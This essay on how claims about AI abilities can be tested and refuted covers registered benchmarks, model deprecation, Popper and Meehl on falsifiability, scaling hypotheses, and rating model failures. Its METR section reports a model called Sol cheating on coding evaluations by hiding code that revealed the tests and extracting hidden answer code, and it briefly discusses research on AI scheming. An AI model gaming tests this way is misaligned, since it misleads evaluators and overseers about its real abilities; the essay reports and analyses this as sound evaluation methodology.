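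What counts as success also needs to be fixed in advance. Before *FrontierMath Erdős*, a team led by George Tsoukalas had run an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom counted only four of these as unambiguously solved. The others were variants, parts of a problem, or cases where the answer depended on what "density" meant, so a reader could honestly put the number of successes at nine, seven or four.

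Registering a test does not make it good. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while writing it in Lean, and the test would record a failure. A company can also try the tasks in private first and register only a test it expects its model to pass. This is harder when someone else chooses the tasks and runs the test, as happened here.

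Open problems also lose their value as tests once someone publishes the solutions, because later models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. Since 17 of the 68 problems were solved within two months, there may soon be too few left, or only the hardest.

### When the model is gone

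A registered test is of limited use if nobody can run the same model again. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that need continued access to a model from those that don't. One success by a closed model is enough to prove that a language model can do something. But to measure how well a model does it, researchers need to know that the same name will still refer to the same system later, and companies seldom guarantee this.

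Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, in which scores changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out at the time that the test had used only prime numbers. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability, though it may never have been able to tell primes from other numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor could check this by testing both versions on numbers that were not prime. Both versions of GPT-3.5 have since become unavailable, so nobody can now run new tests on them.

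Anyone can recheck Astra's Lean proofs from *FrontierMath Erdős*, even if the version that wrote them becomes unavailable. But without that version, nobody can find out whether it would have solved problem 548 in three attempts out of thirty, or with a different harness, because the published record covers only what Astra did under the conditions the testers tried.

Withdrawing a model makes claims about its latent abilities much harder to test, because those claims are mostly about untried conditions. If someone thought of a better prompt for the original GPT-3 today, outsiders could not test it, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model. GPT-3 may have been able to recognise nonsense all along, but new prompts can no longer provide evidence of this.

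Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and credibly assure users that nothing has changed. They know of no company that does all this. Models with public weights avoid most of the problem if somebody keeps a copy and records the software and hardware, which can also affect the answers. For models too dangerous or valuable to publish, a company could deposit the weights with an independent archive that runs tests on request. Outsiders could then try a new prompt on an old model without having the model.

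## Whether qualitative grounds are enough to refute a claim

A registered test such as *FrontierMath Erdős* produces a count, but people give up many beliefs about AI after just reading what a model wrote. Davis rejected rictic's account of GPT-3 after about 25 questions and gave his verdict in words. Whether that was enough depends partly on whether "qualitative" describes the claim or the evidence.

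### Claims without numbers and evidence without numbers

A claim is qualitative if it rules something out without giving a number. Evidence is qualitative if someone judges what a system did by reading or watching it, instead of counting or measuring. A claim can be qualitative when the evidence about it is not, and vice versa.

| | Evidence from reading and judging | Evidence from counting |
|---|---|---|
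| Claim without a number | "No language model can write a sound proof of this theorem"; a mathematician reads the proof | "The new model is better at sums than the old one"; testers compare scores |
| Claim with a number | "Nine in ten of its proofs are sound"; mathematicians read 100 proofs | "Each extra digit halves the odds of a correct sum"; testers count correct sums |

A claim without a number can be very easy to refute. In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no model trained on text alone, not even "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within two years, models trained on text were answering such questions correctly, as anyone could see by reading the answers. If a defender of the claim suspects that the models' training data included discussion of the interview, a tester can ask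 about a cup on a sledge instead.

Popper's own example of a refutation is just as informal and requires no counting. In a footnote to *Falsifiability*, he says that a report of a family of white ravens in the New York zoo is enough to refute "all ravens are black", provided other people can check it.

A claim can include a number and still rule nothing out. "With proper elicitation, this model would score at least 95%" can't be refuted if the only sign of proper elicitation is a score that high, because any lower score can be blamed on the elicitation. "There is a 30% chance that the model has this ability" is compatible with the model having or lacking it, so only a long record of such forecasts could show that the forecaster's percentages are wrong.

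### How much a claim forbids

Popper treated falsifiability as a matter of degree. One claim is more falsifiable than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and more. In his example, "all heavenly bodies move in circles" forbids more than "all planets move in circles", because it covers more bodies. It also forbids more than "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses", because every circle is an ellipse but most ellipses are not circles. A claim can therefore forbid more by being more universal or more precise.

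This table orders claims about models in the same way. Each claim after the first rules out everything that the one above it does, and more.

| Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Some prompt would get this model to solve hard Sudoku puzzles | Nothing anyone could report |
| None of the prompts on this list will | Success with a prompt on the list |
| No prompt will | Success with any prompt |
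| No prompt will get any language model to do it | Success by any language model |

None of these claims predicts a score, yet they range from unfalsifiable to highly falsifiable. Adding a number to a claim makes it more precise, so "the score will rise by 10 to 15 points" rules out more than "the score will rise". But Popper's method can't compare "no language model can solve hard Sudoku puzzles" with "this model gets 20% of ten-digit sums right", because neither rules out everything the other does. So numerical claims as a class are not more falsifiable than claims without numbers.

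Popper thought measuring was better than judging by eye or ear. Someone who measures a length can say how far off the reading might be, whereas someone who judges the pitch of a note can say so only vaguely. This matters most in borderline cases. A reader can easily tell a sound proof from gibberish, but can't tell by reading a few answers whether a model succeeds 85% or 90% of the time.

### Claims that give only a probability

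Strictly speaking, no result contradicts a claim about a success rate. A fair coin has only about a one in a million chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, but it can happen. Popper admitted that this seemed fatal to his account of science, because physicists plainly do reject claims about probabilities. He concluded that they follow an agreed rule. They treat extremely improbable results as ruled out by the claim, and they reject it only if others can reproduce the deviation.

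Suppose a developer claims that a model succeeds at a task at least 90% of the time. The parties might agree to reject the claim if the model gets 82 or fewer of 100 new questions right. A model with a true rate of 90% would do that badly only about once in 100 tests. If the model does that badly again on another 100 questions, the developer can maintain the claim only by believing in a coincidence with a probability of about one in 10,000.

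The rule balances the risk of refuting a true claim against the risk of missing a false one. A model with a true rate of 80% would get 83 or more right about 27% of the time, so the test would often miss a false claim. The parties can reduce both risks by using more questions, but they still have to decide how much of each to accept.

The rewritten claim about nonsense questions, with its target of 90 out of 100, needed no such rule because it predicted the score itself, so a score of 89 contradicts it. But that claim is only about one test, and drawing conclusions about the model's general success rate still requires a rule.

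### Predicting only a direction

Many claims about AI predict only that one score will be higher than another. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl showed why such predictions make weak tests. He started from the observation that two groups of people almost never have exactly the same average on anything. He and David Lykken were analysing data on over 55,000 school-leavers in Minnesota, with 45 variables such as birth order, religion and interest in woodworking. Of all possible pairs of variables, 91% showed a statistically significant association.

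Meehl then imagined two urns, one of psychological theories and one of experiments. Someone draws a theory and an unrelated experiment at random, and uses the theory to predict which of two groups will score higher. If the experiment is precise enough to detect any difference, it will find one, and it will be in the predicted direction half the time. Meehl compared a theory that passes such a test to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

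When a theory predicts only the direction of a difference, more precise experiments make it easier for a worthless theory to pass. With a small sample, such a theory often fails because the difference is too small to detect. As precision improves, its chance of passing rises towards one half. In physics, a theory usually predicts a specific value, so better measurements leave less room for error and make the test harder to pass.

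Claims about prompts are often like the psychologists' theories. Almost any change of wording will alter a model's score slightly, so with enough questions testers will probably detect a difference. If someone predicts that telling the model to take its time will help, and the score rises by half a point, the prediction was correct, but a theory with no merit would have had about an even chance of predicting the rise.

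Meehl (1990) contrasts weak theories, which predict only a direction or an association, with strong theories, which predict a value within a narrow range. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* points out that how narrow a range is depends on which values were plausible beforehand. If the possible outcomes are equally likely, a worthless theory that allows only 5% of them will pass about one time in 20. The table shows how much a pass should raise someone's confidence in a theory they thought 10% likely, assuming that a true theory always passes.

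| Prediction | Chance that a worthless theory passes | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 1 in 2 | 18% |
| A quarter of the range | 1 in 4 | 31% |
| 5% of the range | 1 in 20 | 69% |

But outcomes are rarely spread evenly across the range. Predicting that a leading model will get between 95% and 100% of two-digit sums right confines the score to 5% of the range, but nearly everyone expects that result, so it supports no particular theory. Weak predictions can also be strong evidence when combined. Five independent predictions of direction, all correct, are stronger evidence than one correct prediction confined to 5% of the range, because a worthless theory would get all five right only one time in 32.

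A prediction in words can also be much riskier than a guess that something will rise or fall. In 1818 Siméon Poisson, who believed that light consists of particles, pointed out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. This seemed absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. The wave theory had passed a hard test, and no one had to measure the spot's brightness to see that.

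Meehl's argument is about what a theory gains by passing a test. He complained that psychologists counted successes and failures as if they carried equal weight. He insisted that the logic of failure is the same whatever the theory predicted, because a theory that implies a false statement is false. So a claim that a new prompt will raise the score is refuted if the score reliably falls, provided the other assumptions behind the test hold.

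### The two scaling hypotheses

The demand for exact predictions is central to an argument about whether larger models gain new abilities. Mossel objected to what researchers leave out of their reports. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) object instead to the hypothesis itself, which they divide into two parts.

The weak scaling hypothesis is about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data that it was not trained on. It holds that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training:

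loss = a × (compute)^k,

where a and k are constants and k is negative. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work that found values of k between −0.07 and −0.35. With ten times the computing, loss would then fall by between 15% and 55%. They consider this hypothesis falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling or follow some other curve. But they find it uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss mainly because they expect it to affect what models can do.

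Some text is unpredictable, so researchers often add a constant to the formula to represent the loss that no model can remove. A curve that flattens then refutes even the weak hypothesis only if they fixed the constant beforehand or the curve flattens well above any plausible value for it.

The strong scaling hypothesis holds that new abilities unexpectedly emerge as loss falls. The argument that it is not falsifiable has four steps:

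1. The hypothesis predicts that larger models will gain new abilities.
2. An ability counts as emergent only if it appears suddenly and nobody could easily have predicted when.
3. The hypothesis therefore can't specify which abilities will appear, or at what size.
4. Without those details, no result contradicts it, because if one model shows nothing new, a larger one still might.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with psychology, where some researchers also say that abilities such as language emerge from simpler processes. Those researchers try to explain abilities that people are known to have, so their explanations can fail.

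The conclusion is right about the hypothesis as people usually state it, but the third step doesn't follow from the second. Seismologists can't predict the date of the next large earthquake in a region, but they can predict that at least one will occur within 50 years, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Similarly, someone could list ten abilities that current models lack and predict that a model trained with 100 times as much compute will suddenly gain at least three of them. A model that gained only two would refute this prediction, even though the prediction doesn't specify which three abilities will appear or exactly when.

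The claim that new abilities are unpredictable can be falsifiable too. One good forecast would refute the strong version, that nobody can forecast any new ability, and Howe's forecasts of copying in small models come close to doing so. But a forecast can't refute the weaker claim that some abilities will surprise people, because the next ability may still be a surprise.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also repeat the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that sudden jumps may come from the choice of score, and recommend using several kinds of score and registering predictions in advance. They doubt, too, that tests made for people measure the same thing in models. They mention reported IQs of about 150 for GPT-4 and about 100 for Claude 3, and call such scores effectively meaningless. In people, results on different reasoning tests are highly correlated, which suggests that the tests measure a common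 ability. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, nobody has shown that this holds for models.

This last criticism limits how much exactness helps. A test could contradict the exact prediction "The next model will have an IQ of 160", but the result would show little about the model's intelligence if the test doesn't measure intelligence in models.

### Naming the ability and a deadline

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for predictions of exactly which abilities will appear and when, though they also make a weaker demand when they describe exactness as a good heuristic. A claim that names the ability and sets a deadline can serve the purpose of both demands without predicting a score or a trend.

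Popper explained how a deadline can make a prediction refutable. "Whenever this coin lands heads, it will land tails at some later time" can't be refuted, because the tails could still come later. Two tosses can refute "Whenever it lands heads, the next toss will be tails", because that claim says when the tails must come.

| Claim | Could it be refuted by the end of 2030? |
|---|---|
| Larger models will gain surprising abilities | No |
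| A language model will one day write a novel that wins the Booker Prize | No, it may happen later |
| A language model will gain a surprising ability by the end of 2030 | Hardly, since somebody will be surprised by something |
| A language model will write a novel that wins the Booker Prize by the end of 2030 | Yes |

The last claim contains no measurement, and whether it comes true depends on the taste of a panel of judges. It is still easy to check, because it is clear who won. But it would be a poor test of whether models can write good novels if the rules excluded books written by AI.

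Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad had much the same form. The contest's numerical scores depend on qualitative judgment. Graders read the proofs and award up to seven points for each of the six problems, according to how complete the proof is, and the medals depend on the total. The score is reliable because expert graders follow a marking scheme written for each problem.

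For a claim that a model already has a latent ability, the elicitation budget does the work of a deadline.

### Reading the failures

Reading what a model did is often the only way to find out why it failed. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines tell testers to examine failed runs and separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if modest improvements to the prompt, tools or training would probably fix it, for instance when the model reaches the right answer but submits it in the wrong format. It is real if the model seems unable to do the task. Developers can then estimate how far the score understates the model's ability.

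By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on ARC-AGI-3 was largely spurious, because it rose sharply once the harness stopped discarding the model's reasoning. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, marking a model wrong for not solving an unsolvable puzzle was a fault in the test, whereas wrong moves early in a solvable eight-disk puzzle look like real failures. Somebody had to look at what happened to tell these cases apart, because a score alone would not have separated them.

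Suppose a model fails 40 runs out of 100, and a tester judges that 30 of the failures are spurious. Its success rate is 60%. Repairing the faults behind those 30 failures could raise it to 90%, or less if some of the repaired runs fail for other reasons. As with any excuse for a failed test, the tester should check the judgement by repairing the faults and running the test again.

Two people should also sort the failures independently. Suppose they agree on 32 of the 40, and each calls 28 spurious. That is 80% agreement, but two people who labelled 70% of the failures spurious at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

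kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The readers agree more often than they would by chance, but they differ too often for the exact figure of 30 to be reliable. The conclusion that many of the failures were spurious is probably still reliable.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much a precise number can depend on a judgement of this kind. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people a few minutes to a day.

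METR (2026) reports that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats these runs.

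| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

How cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task could therefore be shorter or longer than the model's time horizon.

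Each way of treating cheating suits a different question. If an employer wants to know how often Sol delivers the work as requested, cheating is a failure. If the question is whether Sol could do the task honestly, it is reasonable to leave out runs in which it cheated, since they were not honest attempts. But leaving them out removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success is a poor way to find out whether Sol could have done the work properly, though some of the cheating is good evidence that it can find and exploit faults in software.

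METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Quoting only the 11.3 hours would leave out these caveats and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion is qualitative, but showing Sol doing AI research without people could refute it. METR based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, so it is better supported than the time horizon but less independent of OpenAI. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

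### Lessons from ape-language research

Reading and judging can also go badly wrong. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, known as scheming, with research in the 1960s and 1970s on whether apes could learn language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. They see signs of the same faults in scheming research.

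The best-known anecdote concerns Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs from American Sign Language. On seeing a swan, she reportedly signed "water" and "bird". She may have been combining the signs to name something new, which would be remarkable, or she may have signed "water" because there was water and "bird" because there was a bird. One success can prove that an ability exists, but only if it is described correctly, and people disagreed about how to describe this one.

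The psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first believed Nim was making sentences. He changed his mind after studying video recordings of the lessons. Many of Nim's signs repeated what his teacher had just signed, and his longer sequences mostly added repetition instead of meaning. Terrace's evidence also came from watching and judging, but he and his colleagues examined the recordings systematically and took into account what the teacher did just before Nim signed.

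A striking transcript from a model is ambiguous in the same way as the swan. If a model writes that it has noticed a trick in a question, it may have noticed the trick, or it may be repeating a phrase from the prompt. Unlike Terrace, testers can remove the phrase and run the same model again as often as they like. An anecdote about a model is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, and testers have less excuse for not running one.

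### Judging blind, by criteria written beforehand

Davis's case against rictic holds up well by these standards. He made his prediction in advance and published his questions, and it is fairly clear which of them make sense. His counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that, with such a prompt, GPT-3 rejects only nonsense. They also make it very hard to believe that it sorted questions reliably. But his sample was small and he chose odd questions on purpose, so his results can't show how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary ones. Settling whether its error rate was 10% or 20% would have required a larger and more representative sample.

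Qualitative grounds are enough to refute a claim when the claim rules out something definite and people who disagree about the claim would still agree that the thing happened. They are not enough when the claim is about a rate or a small difference, or when the judges have seen only hand-picked examples. In many cases between these, the verdict depends on who is judging, and testers can improve the judgement without turning it into a measurement.

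Writing the criteria first prevents judges from changing what counts as success after they see the result. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in Lit2Test, a benchmark in which language models read four related papers and propose a small experiment. Each model must state which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. The refuting result "need not be numerical", as long as the comparison, what is measured and the contradictory observation are clear. For example, the hypothesis that a new search method reduces invented facts could be refuted if the method produces as many of them as simply retrieving more text does.

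Blind judging prevents a judge from favouring a model because of its name. In Lit2Test, another language model compared 1,200 pairs of proposals without knowing which models had written them, and judged each pair twice with the order reversed. In 250 pairs, the winner changed or at least one of the two judgements was a tie. Judging each pair only once would have hidden this uncertainty. Wang, Yuan and colleagues reported these pairs separately and left them out of the main ranking.

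They also tested the judge by putting an obvious defect into a proposal's refuting result. The judge preferred the undamaged version in all 40 comparisons. When they only reworded a proposal, every comparison ended in a tie, so the judge was not simply reacting to changes in style. A human panel could be checked the same way, by mixing in answers whose quality the testers already know.

A second language model agreed with the first on 86% of the pairs with a stable winner, and three people judged a sample. But nobody carried out the proposed experiments, so the benchmark measures how well the tests are designed, not whether the hypotheses are true. Requiring a refuting result made the proposals easier to check but did not by itself make them better.

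Blind judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. If the criteria require only that a proof reach the right conclusion, careful judges will all accept a proof with a gap in its reasoning. Someone who doubts the verdict then has to challenge the criteria, which is possible only if the testers have published them.
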